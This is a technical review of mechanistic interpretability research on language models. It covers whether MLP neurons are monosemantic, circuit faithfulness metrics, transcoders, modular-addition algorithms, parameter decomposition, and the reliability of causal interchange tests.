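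They also used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions on new text. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the neuron was strongly active, simulating its activations from the description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

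The last result is impressive because the text was new and the neuron's response could have proved the description wrong. The 95% figure is less impressive because random text is an easy contrast. Even a description as vague as "American states" would distinguish most passages about Colorado from random text. The figure could also mislead readers about how well a description would work for monitoring. If a neuron were active in one passage in 1,000 and the judge were wrong 5% of the time on both active and inactive passages, the judge would flag about 50 inactive passages for each active one.

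Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. They argue for studying neurons because the important activations have a small set of functions, so their argument can hold even if many neurons turn out to have two or three functions.

The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire had used and proposed harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. These are reasonable tests, because people often want to use interpretability to anticipate behavior in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary web text could miss a mode that only a jailbreak activates.

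### Judging a neuron by its output

Researchers usually label a neuron by the text that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 is active for two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, the Gospel's author is traditionally John, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description of the text that activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

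Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

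They read the output vectors with the J-lens, an Anthropic method that turns a vector into a list of words. It does this by averaging, over many positions in text, how changes at one layer affect the model's output. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and described a version that mostly discards them. Such noise could make the 1% figure too high or too low. A word list can also miss a concept that has no convenient word, which would make the figure too low.

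This neuron has a single meaning only in terms of its output, "John". It responds to at least two different concepts, John the Ripper and the evangelist, so someone who used it to detect religious text would get false alarms from discussions of hacking. Both ways of describing the neuron are valid, but researchers need the output to predict the effect of steering and the input to build a monitor.

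Shone and Dunlap's result doesn't contradict the older evidence, because that evidence was mostly about which inputs neurons respond to. But it weakens the inference from a neuron responding to unrelated text to the neuron doing unrelated things.

### More neurons in larger models

The 92.2% figure comes from only part of one model. The study left untouched the neurons in an extra "shared" expert that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons had to be kept on each token in each model for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

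In all four families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
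| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For the model that Tigges and colleagues used, counting the shared expert raised the share of neurons kept under their rule from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together let inneratom-ai reduce this to 12%. The model is still sparse, but less so than it appeared at 8%, and the large dense models need a greater share.

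The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective when inneratom-ai measured them only on the tokens the router sent to their expert. They looked almost as selective when k-means, a simple clustering method, sorted the same tokens instead. If a router sends mostly legal text to an expert, a neuron in that expert can look specialized in law without doing much to distinguish legal text from other text. This check didn't include the model from the Goodfire study, whose router depends much less on what the token is, so the problem may be smaller there.

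These results qualify the claim that neurons are sparse, but they don't test whether each neuron has a single function. A larger model may use more neurons on each token because it represents more about the text, even if each neuron still does one thing. The increase matters more for anyone who wants a complete explanation of a prediction, because a list of 286,000 neurons would be hard to understand even if every label were right. inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study to test the 90% figure.

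### Compression in the stream

Linsefors (2026) suggests in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* how the toy model and the new neuron studies could both be right. Linsefors expects a transformer working near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

The residual stream has a much greater need for compression. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 neurons. They all write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so there are 112 neurons per dimension, not counting the attention heads. The neurons' output vectors therefore can't all be at right angles to each other, even if each neuron has only one meaning.

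Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere in a network would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. This fits the pentagon example, where ReLU removes the interference from a single active feature but fails when two distant features are active at once. A layer that read from a residual stream in superposition and also computed in superposition would face interference from both.

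Another of Linsefors's reasons comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a network's weights into simpler components. VPD found fewer active components in MLP layers than there were neurons. If the layers were computing more functions than they had neurons, we might expect more components than neurons. This is useful evidence only to the extent that VPD finds every component and doesn't merge several functions into one, since either error would lower the count.

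Hänni and colleagues' construction shows that interference among neurons can be overcome, at least for some sparse tasks. Linsefors makes a prediction about what training produces. The studies by Tigges, Shone and their coauthors are consistent with that prediction but don't establish it, because a neuron can have a dominant function and still contribute slightly to several others through its weak activations.

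### Older findings and the case for SAEs

The toy-model results still hold, because they are facts about small networks with sparse features and the new studies don't change the mathematics. The model is about as plausible an account of the residual stream as it was before, but its main examples no longer support it as an explanation of why InceptionV1's neurons looked so confusing.

The observed firing patterns stand too. Neuron 55 still responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the "dog" neurons still respond to both dogs and cars. Cammarata has reinterpreted "cat and car" as "V shape" and "dog" as "faces the camera". The firing patterns alone don't establish that the car circuit hides a car feature for later layers to recover, and that claim is wrong if other researchers confirm that no later layer recovers it. *Curve Detectors* needs no reinterpretation for the network it studied,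 although the experiment with ten neurons suggests that a network only has a separate detector for each angle when it has enough neurons.

The low scores from 2023 remain correct for the models and methods that produced them, but they are poor evidence about neurons in general. The models, the tools and the meaning of "one job" have all changed since then, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 1.7% to 90% came from each. Running the new methods on the 2023 models, with the old scoring rules, would help to separate their effects.

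Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, which weakens the original case for SAEs. For MLP layers, researchers can no longer assume that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful, or that a learned dictionary must be better. Neurons also come with the model, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size or worry that another SAE training run would produce different units. Retraining the model could still change the neurons, and their labels can be as incomplete as those for SAE entries.

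Neurons are also useful for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their inputs and outputs, without training a new tool. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

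The case against SAEs can be overstated. 高 reports Cammarata's finding that SAE features responded to a range of inputs several times as wide as the original neurons did, and suggests that the features may be artifacts of the method. But a feature can respond to a wide range of inputs and still represent a single concept. A detector for all cars, for example, responds to more inputs than a detector for red sports cars. Some researchers also still find it useful to break neurons into parts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, rotate neurons' weights to look for directions that strongly favor a small set of words. They found that this pattern is a sign of a single coherent concept.

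The argument for SAEs is strongest in the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't single out any axes and superposition is likely. Neuron labels don't cover everything in the stream, because attention heads also write to it and information from many neurons can combine there. SAEs remain one way to search it, though they still have problems with dictionary size, absorption and random seeds. Accurate SAE labels for the stream still hold after the return to neurons, because they were never evidence that the neurons were unreadable.

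## Circuit descriptions in different units

Before drawing a transformer circuit, a researcher has to choose its units, which can be attention heads, single neurons, dictionary entries or pieces of weight matrices. Changing the units makes the old diagram obsolete, but the account of the computation may still hold.

### How GPT-2 picks the right name

The most studied circuit in a language model has whole attention heads as its units. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, which is the gap between the two names' scores before the model converts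 scores into probabilities, averaged 3.56. This corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads, out of the model's 144, that seemed to do this, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
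| Duplicate token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | Send a similar signal, but attend to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | Attend from the last token to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
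| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which replaces what a head sends along one route with what it would have sent for a sentence containing three different names. Three heads strongly raised the correct name's score through the direct route to the output, so the researchers then looked for heads that affected where those three attended, and continued backwards in the same way. They also checked that the three heads copy names in general. When they passed a name through one of these heads' weights, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

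To test the whole circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness, the share of the original difference it kept, was 87%. But they left the MLP blocks in place, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads' part of the computation.

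A faithful circuit can also omit parts that the model uses. If two identical pathways can each produce the answer, a circuit containing only one of them will score perfectly. Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy when they disabled all the name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. They therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the worst sets found some that left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, almost as much as the full model's original logit difference.

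A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. It was more faithful than the 26-head circuit, but it failed the completeness test even on random sets.

The best evidence for the account is a prediction that doesn't depend on either score. If GPT-2 works by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which GPT-2 favored the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered that share to 0.4%.

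### What the 87% depends on

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested Wang and colleagues' circuit with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by replacing the heads' whole outputs. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the faithfulness score rose, and its median was well above 100% when they also followed the circuit's token positions. Using replacement activations from a single other sentence rather than an average lowered the score, as did making replacements at every token position.

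A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores. Scores for single sentences also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

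Some of these choices also change what the circuit has to explain. Replacing a head's output with its average removes information that varies between sentences but preserves what they share, such as the fact that a name should come next. Setting the output to zero removes both. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because a program had written its weights. One of its connections carried only the position of each token. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input left the position unchanged, so the connection seemed unnecessary, but setting the activation to zero removed the position. The network therefore has two correct circuits, one for each test. When the search used the same test that defined the correct circuit, three automatic methods recovered that circuit exactly.

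A circuit's score also depends on the sentences used to test it. The hand-built circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first in the opening clause ("When John and Mary…") than when it came second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in circuits that an automatic method had selected from GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on similar sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people, where 1 means full recovery and a negative score means the circuit favored the wrong name. Because the circuit did poorly even on the kind of sentences used to find it, these results are weak evidence about whether a good circuit would transfer.

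Faithfulness scores can be just as erratic for circuits made of other units. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 0.07 and 3.48 for circuits of SAE entries. Including more entries brought the scores closer to 1, but not steadily.

The claim that the circuit accounts for 87% of GPT-2's performance on this task therefore applies only to one test. Separate evidence still supports the finding that certain heads copy names.

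### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE entries in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject–verb agreement. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, a model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four kinds of sentence, they chose the units using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They scored each circuit on a scale where 0 was the performance with every unit set to its average activation and 1 was the full model's performance.

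A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons scored close to 1. Setting those neurons to their averages in an otherwise intact model brought the model's score close to 0. Circuits made of MLP neurons were similar in size and quality to circuits made of SAE entries for the MLP layers.

The comparison depended on how the researchers ranked the units. They first used integrated gradients, which moves an activation gradually from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and adds up the estimated effects on the answer. Circuits made of neurons then had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE entries. The gap closed when they used RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as linear for the input in question and estimates each unit's effect in a single backward pass. The ranking method therefore accounted for at least part of the neurons' apparent disadvantage.

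The agreement test measured how well the circuits performed, not what their units represented, so similar scores don't show that two circuits describe the same steps. The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas is more informative. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had studied it in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned dictionary entries (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025), and the groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues found in Llama match the categories from that study.

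Arora and colleagues chose and grouped these neurons by hand, guided by the earlier categories, which may explain some of the agreement. Their steering results are harder to attribute to this selection and grouping. Changing the strength of each group except "state" changed the model's top answer as expected from the group's label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals. The results from both kinds of unit therefore support the view that the models go from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, though the evidence comes from two different models.

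The connections between neurons are less manageable. Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons for the agreement task and needed about 100,000 connections to reach faithfulness above 80%.

### Attribution graphs and replacement models

Lindsey and colleagues built their circuits from transcoders. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs the activation it is given, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its entries can replace the MLP's neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to re-examine a known GPT-2 circuit for comparing numbers.

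Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version, in which an entry reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The approximate MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ),

where a(k) lists the strengths of the entries at layer k and D(k→ℓ) holds the vectors they write to layer ℓ. Substituting these approximations for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer transformer, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so it was harder than ordinary text.

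To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the approximation errors back in and fix the attention patterns and normalization at their original values. The outputs then match the original model's exactly by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the entries are right. With everything else fixed, each entry's input is a sum of contributions from earlier entries. A source entry with strength a contributes a·w, where w is the sum over the linear routes between the two entries. These contributions are the connections in an attribution graph.

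The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The entries along each path promote that word's first letter. The researchers cut the number of nodes about tenfold, which loses roughly 20% of the behaviour explained, but a typical graph still has hundreds. The graph also doesn't show why an attention head moved information from one word to another, because the attention patterns are fixed.

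*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) discusses a more basic objection, that a replacement can reach the same result by a different method, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates one such error in a toy model with a known circuit, where the transcoder turned a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations.

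Suppose a network computes "Texas" from "Dallas" at layer 5 and "Austin" from "Texas" at layer 10. A cross-layer entry for Dallas could write "Texas" to layer 5 and "Austin" to layer 10. The sparsity penalty would reward this because it needs one active entry instead of two. The graph would show Dallas leading straight to Austin. A researcher could discover the error by removing "Texas" after layer 5, because the original network would lose "Austin" while the replacement would keep it.

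Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and ran tests of this kind on the original model. The results generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations. The error in the toy model removes steps rather than adding false ones, so it gives more reason to doubt a graph that shows no intermediate step. It gives little reason to doubt the Texas step, which Arora and colleagues also found using the model's own neurons.

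### Adding on a clock

The description of an algorithm can change while much of the evidence for it still holds, as in the case of small networks trained on modular addition. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 7 = 3 on a 12-hour clock.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and others trained a small transformer on this task and reported that it used trigonometry. The network places each number on a circle, with coordinates cos(ka) and sin(ka), where the frequency k sets how far apart neighboring numbers are. It then combines the two angles using

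cos(ka + kb) = cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb)

sin(ka + kb) = sin(ka)cos(kb) + cos(ka)sin(kb),

and scores each possible answer c by cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. Real networks do this at several frequencies and add the scores.

With 30° per hour, 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.866), and 7 is at 210°, or (−0.866, −0.5). The formulas give a cosine of 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is the position of 3. The answer 3 scores 1, and its neighbors 2 and 4 score 0.87.

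Later that year, Zhong and others found that some networks use a different algorithm. They called it the "pizza" and Nanda's the "clock". *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that the pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 8 and 7, the average is (−0.683, −0.683), which is at 225°, halfway between the two numbers' angles. The MLP then doubles the angle to 450°, which is again 90°.

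Averaging also shortens the vector, by a factor that depends on how far apart the numbers are. The pizza algorithm's score for an answer c is

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

For 8 and 7, the first factor is 0.966, so the answer 3 gets a score of 0.966 instead of 1. For 9 and 3, which are on opposite sides of the clock, the average is (0, 0) and every answer scores zero, so a pizza network has to rely on its other frequencies. The clock algorithm still gives the correct answer, 0, a score of 1. Researchers can therefore tell which description fits a network by checking whether its scores depend on a − b.

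Zhong and colleagues established that the MLP doubles the angle by listing its outputs for every input, which doesn't explain how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* argues that the MLP performs numerical integration, with many neurons each contributing a small piece of a sum that approximates an integral. A rough version needs only eight ReLU neurons, two for each absolute value below:

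x′ = |x| − |y|

y′ = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.

For (−0.683, −0.683), this gives (0, 0.966), which points to 3. The doubled angle is only approximate for some other points, and adding neurons that respond to more directions makes it more accurate.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. For example, 8 and 7 have remainders 2 and 1 when divided by 3, which add to 0 modulo 3. When divided by 4, they have remainders 0 and 3, which add to 3. The only number from 0 to 11 with both of these remainders is 3, so 8 and 7 add to 3 modulo 12.

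The networks do this approximately. In one pizza network that added numbers modulo 59, a group of neurons had frequency 15, so their activity repeated every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers. A neuron that was strongly active for one number was also active for the numbers four above and four below it. The group's activity narrows down the answer roughly as a remainder after division by 4 would, and groups with other frequencies narrow it further. The paper found the same pattern in a clock network.

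The periodic structure has survived each revision. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that earlier studies all found separate circuits for different frequencies. The claim that networks add by multiplying sines and cosines now applies only to networks that use the clock algorithm. The remainder account describes what the clock and pizza algorithms have in common, but the distinction between them still holds because they differ in how they combine the inputs and in which sums are hard for them.

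### Circuits made of weights

Neurons and dictionary entries describe activations, which are the results of computation, while parameter decomposition divides up the weights that do the computing. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed the first version, and a second version later that year was easier to scale. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then developed Goodfire's VPD and applied it to an entire small language model.

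VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Piece c multiplies the vector u_c by the dot product v_c·h, where h is the input activation. If v_c is (1, 0) and u_c is (0, 2), the piece doubles the first coordinate of h and adds the result to the second coordinate of the output. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

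A second network learns to predict which pieces the model needs for each token. The rest must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Only testing the removal of all of them at once could miss necessary pieces whose effects cancel. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone does, so VPD counts both as necessary. During training, VPD also searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most.

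The test model had 67 million parameters and four layers. VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and each token needed 205 on average. Randomly removing the other pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level it had first reached after 27% of its training compute. VPD used nearly the same number of pieces when between half and four times as many were available, whereas transcoders used more entries when given larger dictionaries. This stability is an advantage over SAEs, whose entries change with dictionary size.

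VPD also casts doubt on attention heads as units. One head in the test model attended mainly to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous token head. But Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behavior to one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights, both spread across several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. The observation about that head's attention still holds, but the head was only part of the mechanism.

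The size of a VPD circuit depends on the test, just as a head circuit's does. For a prompt in which the model closes an angle bracket, 14 pieces were enough to predict the bracket when all the others were switched off together. The same 14 failed completely when the researchers searched for damaging combinations of the others to remove. The whole decomposition is also vulnerable to such searches. A 20-step search changed the model's predictions only moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but a 160-step search made them almost unrelated to the original (25.3). Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to withstand every such search, but they want theirs to be more robust and don't yet know how much robustness is enough.

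VPD decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations, but it still assumes that simple pieces add up to the weights and that the model uses few of them at a time. It keeps the original architecture, which avoids one of the problems with replacement models. But its graphs show only how strongly the pieces influence one another, not the exact functions that connect them, so nobody can run the model from the graph alone.

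It is also unclear how well VPD works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) gave a language model five texts and asked it to pick the one that didn't belong with a given piece. Guessing would score 20%. VPD's pieces scored 20% for a matrix from Gemma 2 2B and 22% for one from Qwen3 8B, while pieces from their own method scored 62% and 57%. They tested only one matrix per model, so the result may not apply to a decomposition of all the weights together.

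Their method, ASPD, learns the pieces alongside SAE-like features that determine when each piece is active, so it inherits some of the SAE's assumptions, including sparsity. They also point out that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition, since each of its entries reads one direction and writes another. Activation units and weight units therefore partly overlap.

Cao and colleagues used ASPD to revisit the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. They divided all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces, without training on the known circuit. Inside the circuit's heads, they found pieces for detecting repeated names, for induction and for S-inhibition. The repeated-name and induction pieces were among the strongest contributors to an S-inhibition head, as expected from the original account. Removing one query piece and one key piece from that head's weights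 largely suppressed its characteristic attention pattern.

This is good evidence that the account of the name task still holds when the units are weights instead of heads. In that account, GPT-2 detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other one. The evidence that the 26 heads are the right boundaries is weaker, because Cao and colleagues used those heads to decide where to look. Some of the pieces are also less specific than the account requires. One induction head had a piece for "token following a name", but the task requires something closer to "token after John".

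## How much a causal test depends on the mapping allowed

Only some interventions avoid assumptions about how a network stores information. Researchers often use interventions to answer doubts about probes and labels, arguing that a finding no longer depends on such assumptions if changing an activation changes the model's behavior as predicted. Switching off a whole attention head does not require a theory of features. But to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, a researcher has to decide which part of an activation stands for which step, and the result can depend on which mappings the researcher allows.

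### Swapping a variable between two runs

Causal abstraction is a framework for such tests. It treats the network and a proposed algorithm as two causal models, and accepts the algorithm as a description of the network if matching interventions have matching effects. Suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the proposed algorithm is (a + b) + c, which computes S = a + b and then adds c. The usual test is an interchange intervention:

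1. Run the algorithm on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). S is 3 and the answer is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (6, 1, 5). S is 7 and the answer is 12.
3. Run it on the base input again, but use the source's value of S. The answer is now 7 + 3 = 10.
4. Make the same swap in the network, by copying the part that supposedly holds S from the source run into the base run, and check whether the output is 10.

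The share of input pairs for which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Take a network with three hidden neurons that hold a, b and c, and an output that adds them. No single neuron holds S, and copying only the first neuron gives 6 + 2 + 3 = 11. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, looks for variables that are spread over several neurons. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains, DAS learns a rotation of the activation and matches the variable to a few of the rotated coordinates. Training changes only the rotation, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. In this network, the direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2 works. The patched activation is

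h_base + u(u·(h_source − h_base)) = (1, 2, 3) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 4, 3),

and its entries add up to 10.

DAS assumes that the variable occupies a linear subspace. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) lists DAS, sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis as methods that produce linear features.

### Any network, any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then passes the test on every network that meets five conditions:

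- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. A transformer with random weights meets the second with probability one, if we ignore rounding.

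The adding task shows roughly why the theorem holds. Every input has its own activation, so a complicated enough function can identify the input from its activation and rewrite the activation as two numbers, the value of S and a serial number for the input. Swapping S then combines the source's S with the base's serial number. No ordinary input produces that pair unless the source and base already had the same S, so the function can map the pair back to any activation we like, including one that makes the network output 10. The mapping is a lookup table, and it performs the computation that the researcher wants to attribute to the network.

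The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They first used a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear mappings, accuracy dropped in the third layer, which suggests that the equality variables are harder to manipulate there. With a nonlinear mapping, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The apparent location of these variables therefore depended partly on the restriction to linear mappings. The most complex mapping reached over 80% accuracy even when the network had random weights.

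They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the task of choosing "Mary" over "John". The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear mapping, accuracy was 100% for models of every size with random weights, even though these models can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's last condition.

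### Why linearity gives the test content

A causal test is informative only if it can fail. Linear mappings such as rotations can fail it because they can't act as lookup tables. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear mapping came close to perfect accuracy only after training, roughly as the model learned the task. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so restricting the test to them doesn't make it fully reliable.

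Assuming linearity also makes failures ambiguous. A search for separate linear subspaces can miss a variable that the network does store, as with the onion representations that Csordás and colleagues found. Failure to find a variable with DAS was therefore never good evidence that the network lacks it. If we drop the assumption of linearity, the failure shows only that DAS found no linear subspace that plays the variable's role.

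One alternative is to allow nonlinear mappings but take their complexity into account. An eight-layer mapping worked on the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, while one- and two-layer mappings worked perfectly only later in training. The simplest mapping that works therefore gives some information about what the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity, and they note that researchers never settled the same question for probes. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes, can at least show how much a mapping could have memorized.

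Testing on new inputs is more promising. The results for random networks came from test sentences that were new but contained names from the training data. When the researchers tested with new names, the nonlinear mapping failed on the random network but still worked perfectly on the trained one. A mapping that only memorizes names can't handle new ones. This is one task and one model size, so it doesn't establish a general rule, but it shows that test inputs should differ from the training data in whatever the mapping could memorize.

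### The patching illusion

Linear mappings can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes an illusion that arises when a patched direction combines two others, one disconnected and one dormant. The disconnected direction varies with the property of interest but has no effect on the output. The dormant direction can affect the output but doesn't vary across ordinary inputs.

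For example, suppose part of a network has the activation (x, y). The first coordinate is 1 if a sentence has some property and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer reads it. Later layers add y to the score for "yes", but y is 0 for every input. Copying the whole activation from a sentence with the property into one without it changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the score. Patching only along (1, 1)/√2 adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1), so the score rises by 1. A researcher could conclude that this part of the network uses the property, when the intervention created a pathway from the property to the score that the network doesn't otherwise use.

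Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a faithful representation can lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Suppose that x and y are both 1 when the property is present and both −1 when it is absent. Later layers still ignore x, but the property now lies along (1, 1). Patching along that direction raises the score by 2, as does copying the whole activation.

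The reply is right that an ignored component doesn't by itself make an intervention illusory. The two examples suggest that we can identify illusory interventions by comparing the effect of patching the direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. In the first example, patching the direction has an effect of 1 and patching the whole activation has none. In the second, both have an effect of 2.

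### Effects larger than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) makes this comparison on a large scale and proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying the whole activation. In the illusion above, (1, 1)/√2 has an effect of 1 and (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −1, which add up to 0. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

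In six small models, DAS directions had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, the DAS direction changed the output although copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

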